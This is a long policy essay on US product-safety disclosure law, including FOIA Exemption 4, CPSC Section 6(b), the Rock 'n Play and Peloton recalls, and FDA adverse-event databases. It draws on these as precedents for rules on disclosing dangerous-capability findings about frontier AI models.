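# Consumer product safety disclosure law as a precedent for AI risk findings

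## What product regulators know, and what the public may see

Companies that sell goods in the United States must often tell a federal regulator when they learn that a product may be dangerous, but separate laws determine how much of that information the public may see. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees tobacco products, withheld customers' complaints about Juul e-cigarettes, including complaints about use by young people, as commercial information. *The New York Times* sued, and in 2021 a federal judge in New York rejected the agency's argument, as the legal scholar Deepa Varadarajan recounts in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024).

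Besides the FDA, two agencies run the main disclosure systems for things people buy and use. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress set up in 1972, covers more than 15,000 types of consumer product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set up in 1970, covers motor vehicles and their equipment, including tyres and child seats. The three agencies publish what they know under very different rules. Decades of experience with those rules are now relevant to deciding what developers of the most capable AI systems should have to disclose when their own tests show that a system could help someone do serious harm.

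### How a regulator finds out

The manufacturer is often the first to know of a fault, so the law requires it to report. A maker of cars or car parts that learns of a safety defect, or of a breach of a federal standard, must send NHTSA a defect report identifying the product and the fault. The CPSC has a similar rule, as the National Association of Attorneys General explained in a 2021 review of the two agencies. A company must report a product that breaks a CPSC regulation or a voluntary industry standard on which the agency relies, or one that creates a grave enough risk of injury or death. In both systems the duty depends on what the company knows, so there can be disputes about when a series of worrying complaints amounted to knowledge of a defect.

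Both agencies also collect complaints from consumers. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks at how often complaints recur, compares them with the companies' defect reports and considers petitions from the public. It can then send the manufacturer a request for information. Agencies also produce their own evidence. NHTSA rates new cars for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollovers, and it rates child seats for how securely they hold a child and how clear their instructions are. The FDA receives a good deal of evidence before a drug goes on sale, because the maker has to submit its clinical studies to win approval.

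### Warnings, databases, labels and recall notices

An agency can warn buyers about a danger in a few standard ways, which reach different people at different times.

The quickest form of disclosure is a warning, usually a press release. It may cover a whole category of product or name a brand, and the difference matters a great deal to owners. The CPSC can warn about a category freely, but under Section 6(b) it must normally contact the manufacturer before it identifies a particular product. NHTSA has no comparable restriction.

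A database helps people who already have a question. People can search NHTSA's by manufacturer, product and year, and an owner who looks up a car finds complaints, past investigations, the manufacturer's communications and any recalls. The CPSC publishes injury statistics by product category and type of hazard, so a parent can learn that a kind of product injures children, but not which manufacturers' products do. The CPSC also lists products that have violated mandatory standards, and that list names the manufacturer.

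Labels reach buyers before they make a purchase. Every new car under five tons must have a label showing its safety star ratings, and NHTSA hopes manufacturers will build safer cars because shoppers compare the ratings.

Recall notices come last, when the product is already in people's homes or garages. A notice describes the defect and the hazard and tells the owner how to get a repair, a replacement or a refund. The CPSC and NHTSA rely mainly on recalls that the company agrees to, since forcing one is slow. The CPSC brought only six administrative cases for mandatory recalls between 2010 and 2020, and one such case lasted almost seven years. The law treats warning owners and repairing the product as separate steps. A car maker that challenges a NHTSA order in court does not have to fix the cars while the suit is pending, but the government can still order it to notify the owners.

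### The Freedom of Information Act and business secrets

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request records that a federal agency has not published. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and the judge considers the question afresh, with the agency having to show that the exemption applies. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must redact that part and release the rest. A weakness of this system for product safety is that someone has to suspect that a record exists and ask for it.

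Most disputes over disclosing product dangers involve Exemption 4, which lets an agency withhold trade secrets and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information from outside the government. Courts have read "trade secret" narrowly. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many disputes with agencies, limited the term to valuable secrets directly tied to making a product, such as a drug's formula. In 2001, in a case against NHTSA, the same court held that facts about an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption. The fact that a product is dangerous will therefore seldom be a trade secret, so the disputes are over the larger category, called confidential business information or confidential commercial information.

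Exemption 4 covers only information that comes from outside the government, so it does not protect test results that an agency generates itself. It does generally protect a company's data after an agency has copied them into its own document. The D.C. Circuit took that view in 2023, when a passengers' group sought the documents the Federal Aviation Administration had relied on in letting Boeing's 737 MAX fly again after two crashes.

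For 45 years, courts limited the exemption by reading the word "confidential" narrowly. Following a 1974 decision, they asked whether release was likely to cause the company "substantial competitive harm" or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court dropped that approach in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which the Department of Justice has summarised. A reporter investigating possible fraud in the food stamp programme had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through it. Two lower courts ordered release because they found that the figures would do the shops no substantial competitive harm. Six justices voted to reverse. Justice Neil Gorsuch, relying on dictionaries of the 1960s, held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private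 and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues agreed that the old test had asked too much, but they wanted to keep a milder one that required release to cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Breyer observed that people do not file requests for what they can find on Google, so secrecy alone cannot be reason enough to refuse them. That seems right for product dangers, because a manufacturer that has always kept its safety records secret can now cite that practice as grounds for continuing it.

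Appeal courts have since limited the decision, partly by reading the word "commercial" more strictly. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the Bureau of Prisons had withheld the names of companies that supplied pentobarbital for federal executions. The trial judge allowed this because publicity might bring harassment and cost the suppliers business. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that information must be commercial in itself and that the prospect of bad publicity does not make it so. On the Bureau's reading, the court said, an agency and a contractor could hide anything embarrassing by agreeing to keep it secret. The Ninth Circuit reasoned the same way in *Ctr. for Investigative Reporting v. US DOL* (2025) about federal contractors' reports on the make-up of their workforces, and upheld an order to release them.

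This offers limited help with dangerous products. In the pentobarbital opinion, the D.C. Circuit cited with approval its own 1983 holding that health and safety data from makers of medical devices are commercial, since a maker needs such data to get its device approved for sale. The Ninth Circuit also listed records of a product's health and safety experience as commercial information. Under these opinions and the Juul ruling, customers' complaints about what a product did to them may have to be released, while the company's own safety file can be withheld, even if it holds the same facts in better order.

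The remaining limit on withholding is a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. The justices did not mention the amendment in *Argus Leader*, where the request predated it. A district judge in California then decided that Exemption 4 protects secrecy itself, which would mean that every release does harm and the amendment adds nothing. In 2022, the Second Circuit rejected that reading in a suit against the FDA, holding that the exemption protects the company's commercial or financial interests.

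The science writer who brought that suit still lost. He wanted redacted parts of the clinical study reports for a muscular dystrophy drug that a senior FDA official had approved over the objections of several agency reviewers. The court found the evidence of likely commercial harm specific enough. It added that FOIA makes no exception when disclosure would serve public health.

In *Energy and Policy Institute v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026), the Sixth Circuit applied the harm requirement almost document by document. A watchdog group had asked the Authority, a federally owned electricity company, for records that included an insurance policy, which the group thought would show how risky the Authority considered its coal-fired plants. The court could not see what harm would come from releasing emails about scheduling a meeting or naming an industry group, so the Authority had to release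 them. The terms of the policy stayed secret, even though it had lapsed, because they would indirectly reveal how the insurer assesses risk. Judging by these two appeals, the harm requirement does more to release trivial records than records about danger.

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act often does require it. This criminal statute forbids disclosure of a company's trade secrets, processes, operations and much else "to any extent not authorized by law". Before 2019 the D.C. Circuit had held that the Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 covers, so an agency generally could not publish a confidential record even if it wanted to. It is unsettled whether this is still true now that the exemption is wider. The Department of Justice raises the doubt in its guide, and an appeals court expressly left the question open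 in 2022.

Much therefore depends on the words "authorized by law". Congress can supply the authority in a regulator's own statute, as it has for NHTSA. The Secretary of Transportation may release information over a manufacturer's objection if the Secretary decides that protecting the public requires it. An agency can also settle the matter beforehand by indicating that it will disclose what companies send. In a 2020 case about injury records from Amazon warehouses, a federal judge in California held that a company then loses any claim to confidentiality, and the Justice Department has endorsed the same conclusion in its guidance. So whether a safety report can stay secret may depend on what the regulator told companies when it asked for the report.

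### AI findings, and six questions for any disclosure rule

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and current laws define them mainly by the computing power used to train them. A dangerous-capability finding is a test result or assessment showing that an AI model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. For example, a developer might ask volunteers with no training in biology to plan how to grow a dangerous virus, and find that those using the model get much further than those using only a search engine. That result would be a dangerous-capability finding even though nobody was hurt and the model answered questions well, as its developer intended.

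No US product regulator has general authority over frontier models. The FDA can review AI software inside a medical device and NHTSA can investigate software that drives a car, but only as part of their authority over medical devices and cars. The developer in the example has no general duty to report its virus result to either agency or to the CPSC. Its reporting duties depend on newer AI laws in a few states. The comparison with product safety is therefore an analogy and doesn't show what the law requires of a developer today.

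To compare rules that grew up around cribs, pills and cars, it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. What triggers a report? It might be a defect that the company has confirmed, a death, a number of complaints or a bad test result. An early trigger gives more warning and more false alarms.
2. Who receives it? A report may go to the regulator alone, to the owners of the product or to everyone.
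3. How soon does the public learn? A press release can go out the same day. The group that asked about execution drugs filed its request in August 2019, and in January 2023 the appeal court sent the case back for more argument.
4. Who can delay or redact? The company may have a right to object, the agency may have discretion, and a court may be able to stop publication altogether.
5. What evidence must there be? NHTSA puts consumers' complaints in its public database before anyone has established a defect. Before it can order a recall it must make a finding of its own and then give the manufacturer a hearing.
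6. What remedy follows? A recall brings a repair, a replacement or a refund. After a warning or a database entry, it is up to the owner to stop using the thing.

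## The Consumer Product Safety Commission's Section 6(b) and the Rock 'n Play sleeper

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act is unusually restrictive. It normally requires the CPSC to contact a manufacturer before publicly naming its product. Critics blame it for deaths in the Rock 'n Play, a sloping baby sleeper that Fisher-Price sold from 2009 to 2019. Defenders reply that companies do not control what the agency publishes. The dates in the case suggest that the law made a warning slower and harder to issue but did not cause most of the delay.

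### The duty to report and the promise of secrecy

Section 15(b) of the same act requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report dangers to the CPSC. A company must inform the agency "immediately" once its information reasonably supports the conclusion that it has grounds to report. These grounds include rule violations, grave risks of injury and defects that could create a "substantial product hazard", which depends on factors such as the pattern of the defect, the number of units sold and the severity of the possible harm. The duty can apply before a company is certain, but the company can still argue, as Fisher-Price did, that its information doesn't support that conclusion. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CPSC Section 6(b) Data Handling* (2019), a company that knowingly violates the act faces a penalty of up to $100,000 per violation, and up to $15 million for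 a related series of violations.

In return, the company gets a good deal of secrecy. Paragraph 5 of Section 6(b), in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, forbids the CPSC to publish what a company has submitted under Section 15(b) unless one of four things has happened:

- the CPSC has issued a formal complaint alleging a substantial product hazard;
- it has accepted a written settlement with the company instead;
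- the company has agreed to publication;
- the Commission, meaning the agency's voting members, has published a finding that public health and safety require disclosure at shorter notice than usual.

The paragraph also does not apply if the agency has sued over an imminent hazard, if it has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a safety rule, or if the information concerns a court case.

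The Senate staff said the purpose was to encourage manufacturers to share more safety information without fear of a public backlash. Oddly, a fact can have more protection when the manufacturer reports it than when a parent does, because paragraph 5 applies to the manufacturer's report in addition to the ordinary protection of notice and comment, which both reports receive.

### From first notice to publication

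The ordinary procedure applies whenever the public could readily work out who made the product. It runs as follows.

1. At least 15 days before publishing, the CPSC must, as far as practicable, send the manufacturer a summary and give it a reasonable opportunity to comment.
2. The agency must take reasonable steps to assure that the information is accurate, that publishing it is "fair in the circumstances" and that doing so serves the purposes of the act. If the manufacturer asks, the agency must publish its comments too.
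3. If the manufacturer claims that a document is inaccurate and the CPSC still means to publish it, the agency must give a second notice, at least 5 days before release.
4. Before the release date the manufacturer can ask a federal district court to block publication. The judge may do so if the agency failed to take the reasonable steps in point 2.
5. If the CPSC tells the court that public health and safety call for speed, the judge must grant or deny the request within 30 days.

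Suppose a manufacturer uses all the time it has. It objects on day 15, the CPSC rejects the objection the same day, and the second notice period runs to day 20. The manufacturer sues just before that period ends, and the agency immediately asks for a fast ruling. The judge must then rule by about day 50.

Contested cases can take longer than this because the CPSC has no deadline for answering objections, and a judge has none unless the agency asks for one. They can take less time if a manufacturer objects in the first week, since the 5 days can then run inside the original 15. The Commission can also shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it, and the section sets no minimum length.

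The agency can skip these steps if it has sued to have a product declared imminently hazardous, or has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule. It can also skip them for information it discloses while making a rule or in a formal proceeding.

If the CPSC finds that it has published inaccurate or misleading information that reflects badly on a product's safety, Section 6(b) requires it to take reasonable steps to publish a retraction in a manner equivalent to the original. The CPSC must also have procedures for ensuring accuracy, even for warnings that do not identify a company.

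### Trade secrets under Section 6(a)

Section 6(a) deals with trade secrets and confidential business information, roughly the material that FOIA's Exemption 4 covers. Before publishing anything that identifies a manufacturer, the CPSC must give the manufacturer 15 days to mark such information as confidential. If the agency thinks the label is wrong, it must give the manufacturer 10 days' notice before releasing the information, and the manufacturer can sue. If the manufacturer applies for a stay, the agency may not release the document until the court rules on the application.

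Section 6(b) has no such automatic bar. A manufacturer that objects to a warning as inaccurate or unfair has to persuade a judge to stop it, and the section's text does not require the agency to wait in the meantime. The National Association of Attorneys General conflated the two provisions in its 2021 review, which made it appear that a lawsuit would hold up any press release the CPSC wanted to issue and considerably overstated the strength of 6(b).

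### How the rule grew

The 1972 act already contained the notice requirement (then 30 days), the checks on accuracy and fairness, and the duty to retract. It was unclear whether these requirements applied when the agency was answering a FOIA request. Consumer groups, including the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, had requested accident reports about television sets, and the manufacturers sued to stop the release. In *CPSC v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), the Supreme Court sided with the manufacturers. Since then, a journalist's request for a named company's records has triggered the same procedure as a press release.

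In 1981, Congress added most of the manufacturers' present rights, including the second notice, the right to sue, the right to have their comments published and secrecy under paragraph 5. It also created the procedure for marking documents as confidential. *Delay and Secrecy* (Gregg, 2019), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, traces the changes to a compromise with the Reagan administration. Gregg cites Pamela Gilbert, a former executive director of the CPSC, who recalled that the administration had wanted to abolish the agency.

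In 2008, after a wave of recalls of toys containing lead, Congress loosened some of the restrictions. It cut the first notice period from 30 days to 15 and the second from 10 to 5, and it imposed the 30-day limit on judges in urgent cases. The Commission no longer had to print its health-and-safety findings in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. Congress also widened the exception for products that break safety rules. For companies' own hazard reports, it added the fourth route to publication, a finding by the Commission. Until then, if a company refused consent and wouldn't settle, the Commission generally had to start formal proceedings before it could publish the company's report.

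### The Rock 'n Play

Fisher-Price, a subsidiary of the toy maker Mattel, launched the Rock 'n Play in October 2009. It held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle. The company marketed it for overnight sleep, although paediatricians recommended a firm, flat surface. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021) reconstructs the product's history from interviews and company documents.

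Fisher-Price did not have to show the CPSC that sleeping at the Rock 'n Play's angle was safe. In 2010 the agency proposed limiting the angle of infant sleep products to five degrees. The company objected, and the CPSC left inclined sleepers out of its standard. In 2015 a committee led by a Fisher-Price engineer produced a voluntary standard that allowed 30 degrees. The lack of a CPSC rule on angle later affected disclosure, because the agency can name a product without the usual notice if it has reason to think the product breaks a safety rule.

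In 2010 Australia's consumer regulator privately told Fisher-Price that the Rock 'n Play was at odds with accepted advice on infant sleep. In 2011 Canada barred the company from selling it as a sleeper. In December 2012 Fisher-Price learned that a 15-week-old baby had died in a Rock 'n Play the year before. It tried twice to reach the person who had reported the death, then closed the case. In 2013 a paediatrician, Roy Benaroch, wrote that parents were using the product for routine sleep and that this was unsafe. Fisher-Price answered that the sleeper met all applicable standards.

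#### What the agency knew in 2018

The CPSC first raised its concerns with Fisher-Price on 6 February 2018, when it asked for a full report. Fisher-Price had by then supplied reports of 15 deaths. Ten days later, it replied that one of these had involved another product, which left 14, and listed eight infants who had stopped breathing or shown other distress. It denied that these incidents pointed to a defect and attributed many of the deaths to extra bedding or to babies rolling onto their stomachs.

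One of the incident reports was less than two months old. The baby's parents had put him down on his back, in the restraints, and found him face down in the morning. A company executive later told the committee's staff that the police suspected the baby had not been strapped in.

On the day the company replied, CPSC staff's own count stood at 17 deaths. The deputy director of compliance wrote "Holy cow!" and expected the commissioners to "flip".

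In April the company hired the consulting firm Exponent, whose analysis put the risk of death in a Rock 'n Play below the risk in a crib. Robert Kaye, the CPSC's director of compliance, thought the comparison was unsound. Families hand cribs down and buy them second-hand, so sales figures understate how many are in use and make the death rate in cribs look too high. Still, the agency decided it lacked the data to say whether the sleeper was a substantial product hazard. It hired Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher in Arkansas, to find out whether sleeping on a slope made babies more likely to roll over and suffocate.

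On 31 May 2018 the CPSC issued a public alert that babies had died in "inclined sleep products". The alert urged parents to use the restraints but did not name Fisher-Price or the Rock 'n Play, an omission the committee attributes to Section 6(b). Gregg points out that "inclined sleeper" is an industry term, which few tired parents would connect with the product in their bedroom. The agency told parents nothing more specific for the next ten months.

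#### The accidental release

Early in 2019 *Consumer Reports* asked the CPSC for data on injuries and deaths. Employees sent it without removing the names of manufacturers and products. Those responsible later told Senate staff that nobody had trained them on Section 6(b) and that they had not known they were breaking it. The magazine noticed the names, and on 1 April it asked the agency to comment on its findings. The CPSC asked for the data back and *Consumer Reports* refused.

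The agency at first counted 29 recipients of protected data since December 2017. The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding the 2019 Clearinghouse Data Breach* (2020) counted 556, in emails going back to 2010. The inspector general blamed mismanagement and incompetence and found no evidence of a deliberate leak or of collusion with the magazine. The agency then made release harder by routing all requests for incident reports through its FOIA office, with a two-step check, according to CPSC's *Section 6(b) Information Disclosure*.

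#### The recall

On the same day that *Consumer Reports* called, the CPSC sent Fisher-Price a draft warning that named the Rock 'n Play and gave the company 24 hours to comment instead of 15 days. Fisher-Price replied on 4 April. It wanted the warning to tell parents to stop using the sleeper when a baby could roll over, with no mention of three months of age. It also offered a Fast Track recall, a procedure in which the company acts quickly and the agency skips its own preliminary finding on the hazard. The company proposed to stop sales but send existing owners only a new warning label, while the CPSC insisted on refunds.

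The warning naming the Rock 'n Play came out on 5 April. CPSC (2019) reported ten deaths since 2015, all of babies at least three months old who had rolled over while unrestrained. In the same release, the agency told parents to stop using the sleeper by three months or at the first sign of rolling, whichever came first, while Fisher-Price told them to stop when the baby could roll. The Commission had voted to publish a finding that health and safety required immediate notice, so it was able to go from first notice to publication in four days when it chose to.

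*Consumer Reports* published its article on 8 April. Kids In Danger's *KID's Statement on the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play Sleeper Recall* (2019) reports that the article counted 32 deaths, while the House staff put the magazine's count at 29 or more. Four days later, CPSC's *Fisher-Price Recalls Rock ‘n Play Sleepers Due to Reports of Deaths* (2019) announced the recall of about 4.7 million sleepers, with refunds.

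Robert Kaye gave the committee three reasons for the sudden urgency: early results from Mannen's study, further deaths, and the release to *Consumer Reports*. The committee concluded that nobody had been planning a recall before the magazine called, and that the sleeper might otherwise still have been on sale. The timing strongly suggests that the call was decisive, but the study results were arriving at about the same time and might have led to a warning on their own a few months later. Mannen's final report, in September 2019, found none of the products she had tested safe for infant sleep. Her study cost $248,000, while the Rock 'n Play had brought in at least $200 million.

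The recall did not reach everyone. A consumer group surveyed 376 childcare centres in three states and found that one in ten of those that cared for babies still used inclined sleepers. In January 2023 CPSC and Fisher-Price announced the recall again. CPSC's *Fisher-Price Reannounces Recall of 4.7 Million Rock 'n Play Sleepers* (2023) counted about 100 reported deaths, at least eight of them after the first announcement. Fisher-Price said that in some cases it had been unable to confirm the circumstances of the death or that the product was a Rock 'n Play.

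| Date | Who counted | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2018 | Fisher-Price, privately to the CPSC | 14 | Deaths the company associated with the product |
| 16 February 2018 | CPSC staff, internally | 17 | Deaths reported to the agency |
| 5 April 2019 | CPSC, publicly | 10 | Unrestrained babies who rolled over, since 2015 |
| 8 April 2019 | *Consumer Reports*, as cited by Kids In Danger | 32 | Agency data and the magazine's own reporting |
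| 12 April 2019 | CPSC, publicly | over 30 | Rollovers and other circumstances |
| 9 January 2023 | CPSC, publicly | about 100 | All reported deaths, some unconfirmed |

About 70 of the deaths in the last figure became known after the recall, though most had apparently happened before it. Publicity seems to have brought in reports that the agency did not have.

According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022), the CPSC issued a final rule banning inclined sleepers on 2 June 2021, after Congress had scheduled a hearing on them. Five days after the rule, the committee's staff published a report calling on Congress to repeal Section 6(b) and set up a national database of deaths and serious injuries, naming each product and manufacturer. The staff also recommended letting the agency order recalls quickly and requiring manufacturers of novel infant products to prove them safe before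 selling them.

### Peloton's Tread+

By the time that report appeared, the CPSC had named another product against its manufacturer's wishes. In March 2021 Peloton disclosed that a child had died in an accident with its Tread+ treadmill, and the agency opened an investigation. Less than a month later, on 17 April, the CPSC published an urgent warning telling people with children at home to stop using the Tread+ immediately. The agency knew of 39 incidents, including the death, and in several of them the machine had pulled children under its rear roller. As with the Rock 'n Play, the Commission relied on a finding that public health and safety required a quick warning.

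Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" (Axios, *U.S. regulator warns against Peloton treadmill after child death*, 2021) and for 18 days resisted the agency's request for a recall. On 5 May CPSC and Peloton jointly announced a recall of the roughly 125,000 machines. By then, more than 70 incidents had been reported. John Foley, the chief executive, apologised and said the company had made a mistake in its first response (Foster, *Peloton recalls treadmills following child's death, numerous injuries*, 2021). In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million to settle charges that included failing to report the hazard immediately, as Section 15(b) requires.

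The Peloton case was easier for the CPSC than the sleeper case had been in 2018. Peloton had already made the child's death public, and anyone could understand how a roller might drag a toddler under a machine. With the sleeper, the agency had to decide whether the slope had killed babies who might also have died in a crib. But the same provision applied to both cases, and the CPSC could have used it for the Rock 'n Play at any time after 2008.

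### Do companies have a veto?

Gregg argues that Section 6(b) gives companies an "effective veto" over what the CPSC releases. But the National Association of Attorneys General quotes Nancy Nord, a former acting chairman of the agency, as saying that the notion of companies controlling the agency's message was "just not correct" and did not match her experience or the statute.

Nord is right about the text of the law. For ordinary information, a company can comment and sue, but the agency does not need its consent to publish. A judge can block publication only if the CPSC was careless about accuracy, fairness or relevance. Even for a company's own hazard report, consent is only one of four routes to disclosure, and the Commission can take another by its own vote. The charge was much stronger before 2008, when the Commission did not have the option to disclose by vote.

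Gregg's own evidence also suggests that Section 6(b) does not give companies a veto. In 2014 the CPSC sent manufacturers 6,639 notices of proposed disclosures, and in 203 cases it told a company that it was overruling its claim of inaccuracy. Companies have mostly lost in court. In 1982 a maker of baby toys asked a judge to stop a press release about choking, arguing that it should have had a hearing. The judge refused because the section requires no hearing and the information might save an infant's life. In 1998 a federal appeals court let the CPSC release records about Daisy, an airgun maker, because the agency had taken reasonable care. These cases do show, as Gregg argues, that companies use the section to delay disclosure, but the companies had to sue because they could not block disclosure themselves.

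Section 6(b) makes naming a company slow and laborious. In its 2017 annual FOIA report, the agency called the procedures "time-consuming and cumbersome." If a requested document mentions 20 companies, staff have to prepare a copy for each one with the other 19 names removed, then wait for replies. A company can also demand a new notice each time the agency releases the same information. A warning about a category of products avoids these steps, so a small agency always has a reason to prefer one.

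Gregg sees the same habit in the CPSC's years of advice to anchor furniture to walls. The agency did not single out IKEA's MALM dressers until July 2015, after two children had died when the dressers tipped over. This example is weaker because televisions and other manufacturers' dressers also tip over, so the general advice was sensible anyway.

Section 6(b) can explain only part of the delay in naming the Rock 'n Play. CPSC staff counted 17 deaths on 16 February 2018, and the agency named the product 413 days later. A fully contested disclosure, with a lawsuit and a fast ruling, would have taken about 50 days. The health-and-safety finding, which the House staff list among the exceptions, could have cut that to a few days. The agency may also have been able to release information through rulemaking, which the section's notice rules do not cover, because it had proposed a standard for inclined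 sleepers in April 2017. That exception would not have allowed the agency to release the reports that Fisher-Price had filed itself.

Part of the remaining year's delay is understandable. Section 6(b) requires accuracy, Fisher-Price had a statistical argument that its product was safer than a crib, and the agency was waiting for a study to settle the question. But the agency could have reported that 17 babies had died in the product, with the company's comments attached, without proving that the slope caused the deaths. A judge would probably not have found that report inaccurate. Consumer Reports' *Product safety regulator has shown ‘inappropriate deference to industry’ in recent years* describes a Senate minority report that faulted the agency's past leadership for deferring to companies, in this case and others. Deference fits the dates better than the claim that the statute kept the agency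 from speaking.

Elliot Kaye, a commissioner and former chairman, told Congress in 2019 that "people die because of Section 6(b)." David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, called the section a gag and contrasted it with NHTSA's freedom to speak about Takata's deadly airbags. Repeal would remove the delay and the excuse for silence, but it would not by itself make a cautious Commission vote to name a product.

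Industry wants to keep the section because the government can get a warning wrong. A false warning can ruin a product, and a later retraction may not repair the damage. Supporters also argue that the section spares companies a trial by media. One court case gives industry's position some support. In 1989 a judge found that the CPSC had broken Section 6(b) in announcing that a company's dolls were a banned hazard, but he refused to order a retraction because the announcement contained nothing inaccurate or misleading. A company that the agency treats improperly may therefore have no useful remedy after publication, which is a reason to let it object beforehand but a weaker reason to let the objection delay a warning about deaths.

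The other defence of Section 6(b) is that companies report more when they can count on secrecy. This is plausible in general, but Section 15(b) already requires them to report, with penalties for failing to do so, and vehicle manufacturers must send NHTSA their defect reports without any comparable protection.

### Attempts at reform

The CPSC has tried to simplify the Section 6(b) procedure by revising its 1983 regulation, first in a 2014 proposal and again in *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2023). It wanted to drop requirements that went beyond the statute and to reduce the backlog of FOIA requests. The 2014 proposal would have exempted information that was already public or that the agency had previously released in much the same form, but it would have kept the special protection for companies' hazard reports. Seven consumer groups supported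 it. Trade associations objected that it would lead to inaccurate disclosures, and some commenters feared that it would make companies less willing to cooperate. The 2023 proposal received more than 100 comments, including form letters calling for the repeal of Section 6(b), which would require an act of Congress.

In August 2025 the Commission voted unanimously to withdraw both proposals. In the withdrawal notice, *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025), it stated that it did not regard Section 6(b) or the regulation as a bar to publishing information about particular products. It also mentioned unspecified "additional tools and processes" for warning the public. The Commission's stated view of the law is close to Nord's and far from the agency's complaints of 2017. It also makes it harder for the CPSC to blame the statute the next time it issues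 a warning that doesn't name the product.

The Commission that took this view was much smaller than the one that had proposed the changes. By law it has up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate staff wrote in 2019 that a president could remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members in May 2025, and in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while the three challenged them. Peter Feldman, a Republican who had been a commissioner during the Rock 'n Play recall, was then acting chairman. Members of Congress have introduced bills to repeal Section 6(b), including the Sunshine in Product Safety Act of 2021, but none had become law when the Commission gave up its own attempt at reform.

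## Public databases of injury reports: the FDA's adverse events and SaferProducts.gov

If the Rock 'n Play had been a medical device, Fisher-Price would have had to tell the FDA about each death the sleeper might have caused, and the agency would normally have posted the report online with the brand name in it. Fisher-Price could still have denied that the sleeper was to blame. The FDA publishes millions of these reports without first verifying them. Since 2011 the CPSC has run SaferProducts.gov, a smaller, similar database for reports from sources other than the manufacturer.

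One objection to publishing injury reports is that people will take them for proof, but withholding them can also mislead people. For about twenty years, the FDA let some medical device manufacturers keep most of their reports out of its public database, so surgeons who looked there could not see how often their staplers failed.

### Who has to report, and when

An adverse event is harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A device manufacturer must therefore report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, without waiting until it is sure. Under this rule, a company could hardly use the defence that Fisher-Price gave the CPSC, that its reports didn't point to a defect. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains that a company can file a report without admitting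 that its device did any harm.

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drug makers | Events that are both serious and unexpected | 15 calendar days |
| Drug makers | Other events | Periodic reports, quarterly for three years after approval and then yearly |
| Device makers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | 30 calendar days |
| Device makers | Events that call for action to protect the public from substantial harm, or that the FDA has asked about | 5 working days |
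| Device importers | Deaths and serious injuries, to the FDA and the maker; malfunctions, to the maker | 30 calendar days |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths linked to a device, to the FDA and the maker; serious injuries, to the maker | 10 working days |

For drugs, an "unexpected" event is one that the label does not mention. Reports of unknown dangers should therefore reach the agency in about two weeks, while known side effects can be included in the next periodic report.

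Patients, relatives, doctors and nurses may report to the FDA but do not have to. If they complain to the company instead, the complaint triggers the company's duty to report. Manufacturers send more than 95% of device reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, so the system depends heavily on companies reporting promptly.

Manufacturers often send device reports to the FDA late. Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis and his colleagues studied about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. MedTech Dive reported that 71% arrived on time, 4.5% took 31 to 180 days, and 9.1%, or about 400,000, took longer. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. The BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* puts the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, which seems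 to include those with missing or invalid dates, because only about 600,000 are known to be late. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for over half of the late reports, so the FDA could probably fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies.

### One dashboard in place of seven databases

Until 2026 the FDA kept its adverse-event reports in seven databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year. On 11 March 2026 it launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), with a dashboard where anyone can look up a product. AEMS immediately replaced the databases for drugs, vaccines, cosmetics, and animal drugs and foods. The FDA promised to add medical devices, human food and tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, by the end of May. The old drug database published new reports every three months and the device database every month, but AEMS is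 supposed to publish them in real time.

It is unclear whether the device reports moved on schedule. In early June, MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, stated that the FDA had transferred all the historical reports from its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE), which held more than 16 million. But *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, still relied on MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. The agency may have copied the device reports into AEMS and kept the old database running. Similarly, the FDA lists the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which it runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, among the databases that AEMS replaces, but the VAERS website and reporting rules have not changed, as the Association of Immunization Managers pointed out.

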